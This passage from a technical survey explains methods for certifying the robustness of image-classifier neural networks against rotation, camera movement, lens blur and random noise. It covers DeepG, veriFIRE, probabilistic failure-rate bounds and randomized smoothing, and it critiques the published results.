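| Several lines below and above | 0.2 | exact |
| Range split at 1, one line each | exact | exact |

If each pixel has constant bounds, the set includes a row in which the light line has vanished. One upper and one lower linear bound are no better here, because the pixel's value rises and falls by the same amount. Two upper linear bounds follow the peak exactly, but adding lower ones doesn't help, because the largest of several straight lines can't follow a peak from below. Splitting the range removes all the slack.

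### DeepG: sampling, then correcting

Early verifiers for rotation passed intervals through one operation at a time, so the imprecision from the sine, the products and the averaging accumulated. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) instead treated the whole transformation as one function of its parameters. Its system, DeepG, searches for a straight line just below the curve of each pixel's value and another just above it.

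It finds the lower line in three steps, which they illustrate with one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by 0 to $\pi/4$ radians (45 degrees):

1. DeepG computes the pixel's value at sampled angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays below these points and as close to them as possible, here $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$. This line is not yet a valid bound. At angle 0 it gives 1.07, although no pixel can exceed 1.
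2. DeepG bounds how far the line rises above the true curve at any angle, including those it didn't sample. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the line is 0.03 below the curve at the middle of an interval 0.02 radians wide, and the gap changes by at most 4 per radian, then the line is at most 0.01 above the curve anywhere in that interval. DeepG keeps halving the interval with the worst bound until the answer is within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the violation is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
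3. It lowers the line by the sum of the two, which gives $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$. This bound holds at every angle in the range.

DeepG repeats this for each pixel and passes the lines to DeepPoly, the verifier that Mziou-Sallami and Adjed used for blur. The resulting set links the pixels through the shared angle, but each pixel can still vary independently between its two lines.

DeepG certified far more images than intervals did. On MNIST, it certified 87.8% of correctly classified images for every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, while intervals certified 7.1%. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% and intervals certified 28.4%. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 71.2% of clean images correctly, so its certified accuracy was roughly 63%. A random search found errors on 10.8% of the correctly classified images, which left 1.4% undecided. On a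 larger network, with 312,000 neurons, DeepG certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, while intervals certified 1.3%.

These networks had training suited to the task. Balunović and colleagues trained each one on images altered by the transformation they meant to certify, and added adversarial training in a norm ball. For MNIST digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction, they measured the effect of each ingredient:

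| Training | Random search finds an error | DeepG certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial, norm ball | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Shifted images | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Both | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Training on shifted images accounted for nearly all of the reduction in errors. Adding adversarial training reduced errors only slightly further, but it raised the certified share by 30 points, presumably because the bands include independent changes to each pixel, and DeepPoly can prove robustness only if the network tolerates those changes. Norm-ball training can therefore make geometric robustness easier to certify even when it barely improves that robustness.

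Later tools tighten the bands or compute them faster. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines on each side of the curve and report that they resolve up to 32% more cases. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, kept DeepG's single pair of lines but reorganised the calculation for graphics processors. They proved that the best line always touches one of the sampled points, so the tool can calculate its slope directly instead of solving a linear program. They also replaced the repeated halving with a fixed grid. Their method is up to 526 times faster than DeepG. A faster tool can also be more precise, because it can split the range of angles into more pieces. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want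 to use the method on networks that detect runways during landing.

### Moving the camera

When a camera turns or moves, the image can change in ways that rotating or shifting the image cannot reproduce. For example, the near side of a sign grows and the far side shrinks. A formula called a homography exactly relates any two views of a flat surface. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Batten and colleagues to these changes of view.

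If the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$ (yaw), the pixel at $(u, v)$ shows what was previously at

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u - x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi}, \qquad v_0 = y_c + f\,\frac{v - y_c}{f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi}$$

where $(x_c, y_c)$ is the centre of the picture and $f$ the focal length in pixels. With $f = 50$ and a turn of 5 degrees, the centre pixel takes its value from 4.4 pixels away, and a pixel 16 columns to the right of it from 5.0 pixels away. The division produces this stretching. It also causes a difficulty for the bounds, because the slope grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero. For the second pixel that happens at about 72 degrees. Durand and colleagues worked out where the slope is steepest for each kind of movement and checked that the dangerous angles lie far outside the ranges they verify.

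The remaining steps follow Batten and colleagues. The program samples the pixel's value, fits two lines on each side, uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the largest violation, and moves the lines outward by that amount. Venus, the verifier from the blur experiments, then checks the classifier on all images whose pixel values lie between these lines. The method assumes that the lens is known and that nothing blocks the view. If the camera changes position, the scene must also be flat. Turning the camera on the spot doesn't require a flat scene because it reveals nothing hidden behind objects.

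Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets, including German traffic signs (GTSRB). These are the shares proved robust:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
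| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The values in metres are nominal for these datasets. The simplified formulas treat each picture as lying flat on the ground beneath the camera, which is unrealistic for images of handwritten digits or frogs.

Roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture, so the first row can be compared with DeepG, which certified 87.8% of MNIST images over a range twelve times as wide. The networks differ, and only DeepG's is known to have been trained on rotated images. Training probably explains more of the difference in results than the verifiers do, since Durand and colleagues' bands are tighter than DeepG's.

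They conclude that the networks have systematic weaknesses to camera movement. The table supports this less firmly than it seems, because it counts only proofs, and 178 of the 600 traffic-sign queries timed out. As with the pixel box for blur, a counterexample inside the bands may not be a view that any camera movement produces. To confirm a weakness, a developer would have to render the view at the suspected angle and run the network on it.

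The tolerance in these experiments was 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels. The program moves each line outward by at least that much, so even a pixel that the camera movement leaves unchanged gets a band of 0.01 on either side. The verified set therefore contains something close to a norm ball of radius 0.01 in addition to the camera movement, and networks without special training often can't be certified for a ball of that size.

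This matters most for small movements, such as those Durand and colleagues considered when verifying a classifier that judges whether the runway is visible during an aircraft's approach. They could certify it on only 16% of test images for movements of 10 cm, and on 1% for turns of 1 degree. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a point one kilometre away by a tenth of a pixel. A change this small is unlikely to alter the answer on most of the other 84% of images. If the runway test used a similar tolerance, the slack in the bands could easily outweigh the effect of the movement.

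Certification also fails more often over wide ranges. On MNIST, the share certified for yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Some of these failures probably reflect real classifier errors, but the bands also widen with the range, which can make certification fail even when the classifier is correct. Splitting the range, as DeepG does, would separate the two causes.

The error model is also inexact at the edges of the picture. When a camera turns, parts of the scene enter the frame that the original photograph doesn't show. Durand and colleagues filled this gap with black. A real camera would record more road or sky there, so the set includes unrealistic images with black borders and omits the true views. When they instead filled the gap with a mirror image of the nearby pixels, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees rose from 34% to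 42%. The choice made no difference for the traffic signs.

### veriFIRE: a network that imitates a lens

Sometimes a developer has no convenient formula to bound. This was the case in *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a project of the defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on an airborne system that searches infrared video for wildfires. One network picks out suspicious spots, and another scores each spot from two crops of 25 by 25 pixels, one taken before the suspected fire and one after. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The team verified the scoring network, which has about 92,000 parameters.

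Their simpler requirement is that a stronger fire should not look less like a fire. They took recorded backgrounds $b$ without fires, added a fire pattern $t$ to the later crop, and multiplied the pattern by an intensity $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. The image $b + \alpha t$ is linear in $\alpha$, so an ordinary prepended layer suffices. α,β-CROWN checked whether

$$f(b + \alpha t) \ge f(b + t) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in [1, 2]$$

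where $f$ is the network's score. It solved all 2,011 queries in under five minutes each. The property held for 1,134 of them (56.4%) and failed for 877 (43.6%).

Refaeli and colleagues call this property monotonicity, but it is weaker than that because the score may rise and then fall as the fire grows, as long as it never drops below its starting value. A failure does not necessarily mean a missed fire, because even the smallest drop below the starting value counts, including when the score stays far above the alert threshold. The 43.6% figure is useful to a developer because it shows that the network often responds in the wrong direction to a stronger signal, but it does not measure how often the network misses an alarm.

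The harder requirement concerns the lens. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the lens spreads its light over a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The spread depends on the fire's position $(x, y)$ within the central pixel and on a blur parameter $\sigma$, which differs between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a function $\psi(x, y, \sigma)$ that gives the 25 pixel values, which are multiplied by the fire's intensity $I$ to produce the patch. The system should raise an alert for every position, every admissible blur and every intensity between two limits.

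The manufacturer's function is a nonlinear simulation that verifiers can't process. The team therefore trained a small network $B$, with 18,521 parameters, to reproduce its output from the four inputs. They placed $B$ in front of the scoring network, with a fixed layer $E_b$ between them that inserts the patch into the background. The composed query is

$$f\big(E_b(B(x, y, \sigma, I))\big) \ge \tau \quad \text{for all } x, y, \sigma, I \text{ in their ranges}$$

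The position may vary by half a pixel in each direction. The ranges of $\sigma$ and $I$ are confidential. With a graphics processor and a limit of four hours per query, α,β-CROWN gave these results:

| Result | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27.2% | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Counterexample | 212 | 10.5% | 44 seconds |
| Timed out | 1,251 | 62.2% | 4 hours (the limit) |

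The counts add up to 2,011, although the setup description mentions only 1,698 backgrounds. Refaeli and colleagues give an overall average of 2,188 seconds (about 36 minutes), but that counts each timeout as zero. Counting each timeout as the full four hours raises the average to about 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The timeouts occurred with only four free parameters, few compared with a norm ball, so they qualify the earlier observation that having few parameters makes verification easier. The parameters here cover their entire operating ranges, and the verifier must also handle the curved response of $B$ before the scoring network. The cGAN problems also put a generator with few inputs in front of another network, but α,β-CROWN solved them all, perhaps because their input ranges were narrower.

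### What a proof covers when the imitation has errors

The 548 proofs concern the patches that $B$ produces. They extend to those that the manufacturer's function produces only if the two functions agree closely enough over the whole range. Refaeli and colleagues measured the difference on training samples and on separate validation samples. They found errors below the sensor's noise floor and argue that the error is therefore negligible.

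The first of two gaps in this argument is that samples don't cover the points between them. If $B$ were badly wrong in one-thousandth of the parameter range, a validation set of 1,000 random points would have a 37% chance of missing that region entirely.

The other gap would remain even if the error were small everywhere. A network that tolerates sensor noise can still fail under a much weaker change in the wrong direction. At any given setting, the error of $B$ is a fixed pattern of 25 numbers rather than random noise, and that pattern could lower the score. A proof that the score stays at or above $\tau$ leaves no margin for such a drop.

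A bound on the error would close both gaps. Suppose that $B$ differs from the true patch by at most $e$ at each pixel, for every setting of the four parameters. The developer can then verify

$$f\big(E_b(B(x, y, \sigma, I) + n)\big) \ge \tau \quad \text{for all } |n_k| \le e,\; k = 1, \dots, 25$$

The true patch always lies in this larger set, so the proof covers it. But the larger set adds 25 free parameters to a query that already times out more than half the time.

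The error bound could come from DeepG's technique, which samples a function and then bounds how much it can change between samples. This requires a limit on how fast the manufacturer's function can change, which the manufacturer may be able to supply. With that limit, the developer might not need the imitation, since the same technique could bound the 25 pixels directly with linear functions of the four parameters. Refaeli and colleagues leave verifying $B$ to future work.

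*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) includes the physics in its proof from the start. The task is to locate a camera from a picture of a known object, such as the markings on a runway. For a range of camera positions and angles, the method computes a region that each corner of the object must fall in, and marks every pixel that the object could cover. This accounts for every possible view in that range, provided that the object's shape and the camera's properties are within the stated limits. The method only handles flat-sided objects and black-and-white pictures from an event-based camera, a sensor that responds to changes in light.

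Even an exact copy of $\psi$ would differ from the real sensor. Refaeli and colleagues report that laboratory measurements confirmed the manufacturer's model has an error well below the sensor noise, but this result applies only to the settings measured. The model also treats light outside the 5 by 5 patch as negligible. Each proof covers only one recorded background, which contains one sample of sensor noise.

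### Generated images as perturbation sets

No manufacturer can supply a function for changes such as a different handwriting style. A generative model, a network trained to turn random numbers into realistic images, can be used instead. A verifier treats the random numbers as the free parameters and the generated images as the perturbation set. As before, the set may omit some real images or include unrealistic ones.

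Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed this for MNIST and checked directly for unrealistic images. They showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. The other four were either illegible or looked like the wrong digit. Misreading those isn't a fault in the classifier, but one illegible digit in the set can prevent a worst-case proof.

Missing images are harder to find, because nobody can inspect what a generator never produces. Fijalkow and Gupta trained one generator on ordinary digits and another on digits that were also rotated, sheared and shifted. All eight classifiers they tested scored above 99% on the standard test set. The classifiers scored between 97.8% and 99.6% on images from the first generator, but only between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from the second. The first generator evidently produces few of the tilted and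 shifted digits that cause errors, so a proof based on it would cover few of them.

They also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger collection of digits and obtained similar results from both. This shows that the choice of sample matters little. They conclude more broadly that the choice of generator matters little, as long as it is reasonably good, but both halves came from the same collection. If that collection contains no smudged digits, neither generator will produce them.

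A developer can test for missing images by taking real photographs from outside the generator's training data and searching for the random numbers that reproduce each one most closely. If pixels still differ by up to $e$, adding a norm ball of radius $e$ around every generated image brings those photographs into the set, but it also adds thousands of free parameters and many more unrealistic images.

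Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) make a similar trade-off in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*. They study radio links that carry a neural network's internal features, with interference produced by a trained generator. To keep verification manageable, they compute a guaranteed range for each of the generator's outputs and verify the box formed by those ranges. The box contains all the noise this generator can produce, along with combinations of values it cannot. They proved 263 of 600 properties. An attacker with a different generator could still produce noise outside the box.

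## Guarantees that hold with high probability

A developer who expects random noise, without an attacker, can settle for a limit on how often the noise causes an error. Let $D$ be a distribution over altered versions of an image $x$. The failure probability is

$$q = \mathbb{P}_{X \sim D}\big(m(X) \le 0\big)$$

and the classifier is probabilistically robust at $x$ if $q$ is at most a stated limit.

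*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that $q$ measures how likely the noise is to produce a counterexample, and is zero if the noise cannot produce one. But counterexamples can exist even when $q = 0$. For example, independent Gaussian noise has zero probability of brightening every pixel by exactly the same amount, so a classifier that failed only on uniform brightness shifts would have $q = 0$ under that noise.

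Most methods estimate $q$ by running the network on random draws.

### How many draws a failure rate needs

Suppose a developer draws $n$ noisy copies of an image independently, and the network classifies all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of this happening is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

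A network with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in 20.

The number of pixels and the design of the network don't appear in the formula. Sampling therefore works on networks that no verifier can handle, but small failure rates need many draws. On a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million draws. The last column of the table applies that speed:

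| Failure rate to support | Draws without a failure | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 36 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25 days |

One failure among the $n$ draws raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. The developer has to fix $n$ in advance, because somebody who keeps drawing until the result looks good will pass bad networks more often than one time in 20.

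Raising the confidence in a bound takes far fewer extra draws than lowering the failure rate it guarantees. If a developer tests 1,000 images this way, up to about 50 of the bounds could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 are correct, the developer can allow each bound a 0.005% chance of error. The 3 in the formula then becomes $\ln 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$, so each image needs only 3.3 times as many draws.

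### Searching for rare failures

Webb and colleagues reduce the number of draws with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

1. Draw $N$ altered images from the noise distribution and compute their margins.
2. Find the threshold below which the lowest tenth of the margins lie, and keep only those images.
3. Copy the survivors until there are $N$ images again. Then make a long series of small random changes to each copy, accepting changes at a rate that preserves the noise distribution and rejecting any that lifts the margin above the threshold.
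4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the fractions kept at each round.

The two-pixel classifier fails on about one in 10,000 images when the noise is uniform over the ball of radius 0.101. The lowest tenth of the first batch has margins below about 0.062. Among images with margins that low, a tenth fall below 0.018, and a tenth of those fall below 0.0044. The fourth threshold is almost zero, so the estimate is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, although each step measured an event with probability one tenth.

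Nine such steps are enough for a failure rate of one in a billion. With 10,000 images and 1,000 small changes per image in each round, this takes about 80 million runs of the network. Plain sampling needs 3 billion runs to support a rate that low, and far more to measure it.

Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already proved or disproved 500 properties of this network, 172 of which had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On image classifiers, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

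When splitting finds a failure, it also produces the image, so the finding is as conclusive as a verifier's counterexample. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence, because the estimate is provably unbiased only if each round samples perfectly from the images below the threshold and the margin varies continuously. In practice, the copies start identical and make a limited number of moves. If the failures lie in a small pocket surrounded by images with high margins, the search may discard every image near the pocket in the first round. CIFAR-10 needed more moves per round than MNIST for the same accuracy, which suggests the problem grows with the number of pixels.

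The method also lacks a confidence bound like $3/n$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against it for that reason. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated failure rates below $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$, as zero. Nobody can check such an estimate by direct sampling, and no measured noise model is accurate that far into its tails. These tiny values can still be useful for comparing networks. In the same experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during certified training for radius 0.1. Its failure rate fell under noise of radius 0.2, but began to rise under noise of radius 0.3 after about 20 passes through the training data.

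### Conformal bounds

Conformal inference uses random draws to bound a quantity, such as a classifier's drop in margin, instead of counting failures. The developer draws $m$ altered images, computes the drop for each and sorts the results. If the next image comes from the same distribution, its drop is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability $1/(m+1)$.

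That probability is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use a two-level guarantee that separates the two sources of chance. If $R_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th smallest of the $m$ values, then

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}\big[R_{\text{new}} \le R_\ell\big] > 1-\varepsilon\,\Big] > 1 - F(1-\varepsilon)$$

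where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $m+1-\ell$. The inner probability concerns new images, and the outer one concerns luck in the original sample.

If the developer uses the largest value, so that $\ell = m$, then $F(1-\varepsilon)$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For 3,000 draws and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this is 5%, the same as in the $3/n$ rule. The conformal bound therefore needs no fewer draws, but it also gives a lower bound on the margin. If the original margin is 0.2 and the largest drop in 3,000 draws is 0.12, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of noisy copies keep a margin of 0.08 or more.

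Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel. They compute one region for the network's entire output, so a single guarantee covers all the pixels. Separate guarantees for each pixel would be useless, because on a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a failure chance of 0.1% per pixel could add up to more than 100%. To build the region, they enclose the outputs of one batch of altered images in a convex set, use a second batch to bound how far new outputs can fall outside it, and enlarge the set by that amount.

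The method needs no assumption about the network, but new images must come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Hashemi and colleagues define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same under *every* allowed alteration. A sampled guarantee cannot establish that, because it shows only that the label rarely changes under the sampled distribution.

### PRBench: which training lowers the failure rate

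In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods by the failure rates of the resulting networks. They trained 229 networks with 10 architectures on seven datasets. The methods were ordinary training, six forms of adversarial training, four methods that train on randomly altered images, and a hybrid. The hybrid runs several attacks on each image and trains on the counterexample surrounded by the largest region of other counterexamples.

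Their main measure, probabilistic robustness (PR), is the average share of noisy copies that a network classifies correctly, counting only images it gets right without noise. The first three columns of figures in the table are published results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise in L-infinity balls of radius 0.03 and 0.12. The last two columns are PR multiplied by clean accuracy, which approximates the share of *all* test images that the network gets right under noise.

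| Training | Clean accuracy | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

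Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it. Training for probabilistic robustness, however, does not give resistance to attack. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network kept 46.3% accuracy, while the networks trained with uniform noise or the other risk-based method in that comparison fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at random noise.

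The last two columns weaken that suggestion. Under mild noise, the adversarially trained network's accuracy is about nine percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, because it misclassifies many more clean images. It matches the network trained on Gaussian noise only under strong noise. Errors on clean images and errors caused by noise both affect a user of the classifier, although excluding images that were misclassified without noise makes sense for measuring local robustness, and Zhang and colleagues report the loss of clean accuracy separately. Noise training is also much faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 160 for the hybrid.

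The comparison covered uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, each applied to every pixel independently. The results therefore don't extend to fog or low contrast, where adversarial training lowered accuracy in the earlier experiments. At the strictest threshold reported, a failure rate of 1% per image, the adversarially trained network met the threshold on 98.0% of the images it classified correctly, and the ordinary network on 89.8%.

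### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far use noise to represent what a camera might do. Randomized smoothing instead adds noise to prove robustness to a different set of changes. It turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image.

Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that $f$ assigns to the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that $g$ keeps its answer for every change of Euclidean length less than

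$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

provided that $p$ is above one half. The proof asks how much damage a change $\delta$ could do to the vote. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The copies that become more likely are those far out in the direction of $\delta$, so the vote suffers most if all of $f$'s errors lie there, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For this worst possible $f$, the vote share falls from $p$ to

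$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other base classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well. The formula is the earlier one for a linear classifier, $q = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, solved for the distance, but here it holds for the smoothed version of any classifier, however curved its boundaries.

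Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class as its guess.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many receive that class.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, it puts the bound into the formula and reports the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

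With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. The certificate covers every change of length up to 0.58, but ordinary sensor noise is usually longer than that. The noise that the program adds to a 32-by-32 colour image has a typical length of $0.25\sqrt{3072} \approx 14$, about 24 times the radius, so the certificate does not guarantee that the classifier tolerates it. For an engineer worried about sensor noise, the intermediate result $p$ is more informative than the radius, because it directly measures how often $f$ is right under Gaussian noise.

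The certificate also applies only to $g$, not to the original network $f$, so the finished product must classify many noisy copies of each camera image to have the guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found that classifying 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the vote was too close to give a prediction for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

### Limits of cost and image size

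*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports smoothed classifiers that certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. The larger radius required noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. At the time, smoothing was the only certified method that had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. But a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, changes each value by only a third of a brightness level.

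The same arithmetic limits what smoothing can prove about L-infinity balls. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ over $d$ values contains changes of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so covering a radius of 8/255 on a 224-by-224 color image requires a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the lower confidence bound on $p$ is 0.99993 and the certified radius is only $3.8\sigma$. Reaching 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. More samples help little, since a radius of $5\sigma$ requires about 24 million copies.

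Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reply that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 picture gives a 56-by-56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so $\sigma$ can grow in proportion to the picture's width, and the certified radius grows with it. This is a fair defence of the Euclidean radius, but the certified L-infinity radius, which bounds the change to each pixel, stays constant. It equals the Euclidean radius divided by $\sqrt{d}$, which also grows in proportion to the width.

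The amount of computation randomized smoothing requires is still a problem in 2026. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say that it typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 network runs per image, and that useful radii generally require a base classifier trained on noisy images. Their alternative runs the network once, approximates its response to noise with a linear function, and samples from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

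They also claim that the formal guarantee still holds, which is harder to accept. Their confidence bound covers random error in sampling from the approximate distribution, but the theorem needs a bound on the real network's $p$. A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, and the noise in smoothing is large. The certificate therefore depends on a bound for the approximation error, as with veriFIRE's imitation of a lens.

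### Smoothing over blur and brightness

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of image size by adding randomness to the parameter of a change instead of to the pixels. For brightness, the smoothed classifier draws many random shifts, applies each to the whole picture and takes a vote. A shift of $b$ followed by a random shift of $\varepsilon$ is a single shift of $b + \varepsilon$, so the smoothing theorem applies to one number. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25 and $p = 0.99$, the vote cannot change for any shift below 0.58, which is more than half the full brightness range. When the noise is on the pixels, the guarantee covers only a few brightness levels per pixel.

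The argument requires two changes in a row to equal one change of the same type. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call such changes resolvable. Brightness shifts lose this property when pixel values are clipped. If a camera brightens a pixel from 0.8 by 0.5 and clips it to 1, a later shift of −0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. The simple certificate therefore doesn't cover overexposed pictures, and neither do deterministic proofs of brightness robustness.

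Gaussian blur is resolvable too, because two blurs in a row act like one whose squared width is the sum of the two. Blur can't be negative, so Gaussian noise fits it badly, and Li, Rimanic and colleagues show that an exponential distribution works better. The radius takes only a few lines to derive. Let the random squared width have density $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. An extra blur of squared width $\alpha$ moves this density to the right, which multiplies it by $e^{\lambda\alpha}$ wherever it is not zero. The share of wrong votes was at most $1 - p$, so it is now at most $e^{\lambda\alpha}(1-p)$. The vote holds while this is below one half:

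$$\alpha < \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the certificate covers any extra blur whose squared width is up to 3.9 times the average used for smoothing.

Rotation is not resolvable, because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so two small rotations don't exactly equal one large one. For rotations, TSS works somewhat like DeepG. It samples many angles, bounds how far the picture can change between neighbouring samples, and uses smoothing with pixel noise to cover the difference. On ImageNet, it certified 30.4% of test images for every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Deterministic verifiers have certified rotations only on much smaller networks. However, TSS's guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

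### Known noise or a worst-case budget

An engineer can measure sensor noise, and 3,000 samples from the measured distribution are enough to support a useful guarantee about a network of any size. But the guarantee's confidence level accounts only for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative of that distribution, not for errors in the noise model, which more samples would not correct.

Classifier A from the earlier comparison, which classifies images by overall brightness, shows how large the effect can be. Under independent noise of standard deviation 0.08, it fails about twice in 10 billion draws. A test with 3 billion draws would more likely than not show no failures, in which case the developer could claim a failure rate below one in a billion. If the camera instead shifts the brightness of each row of pixels by a random amount with the same standard deviation, the classifier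 fails 26% of the time.

Small calibration errors also matter when the failure rate is low. If the noise is independent but 10% stronger than measured, classifier A's failure rate rises more than thirtyfold. The Poisson-Gaussian model and careful calibration reduce this risk, but they don't account for the correlation that processing introduces.

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use a worst-case noise model. Their networks estimate a camera's position and angle from a black-and-white picture of a known flat object, such as a traffic sign, taken with an event-based camera. The model allows noise to flip up to $n$ pixels anywhere in the picture, whether they are scattered, clustered along the edge of the sign or caused by a systematic sensor fault. Santa Cruz and colleagues chose this model because,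 they argue, noise in such cameras is usually structured, so a guarantee based on independent pixel errors would fail on the patterns that occur in practice.

Flipping $n$ pixels in a black-and-white picture changes it by a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{n}$. If a change of length 1 can move the network's estimate by at most $L$, this noise adds at most $L\sqrt{n}$ to the certified error. Flipping any 25 pixels therefore adds at most $5L$.

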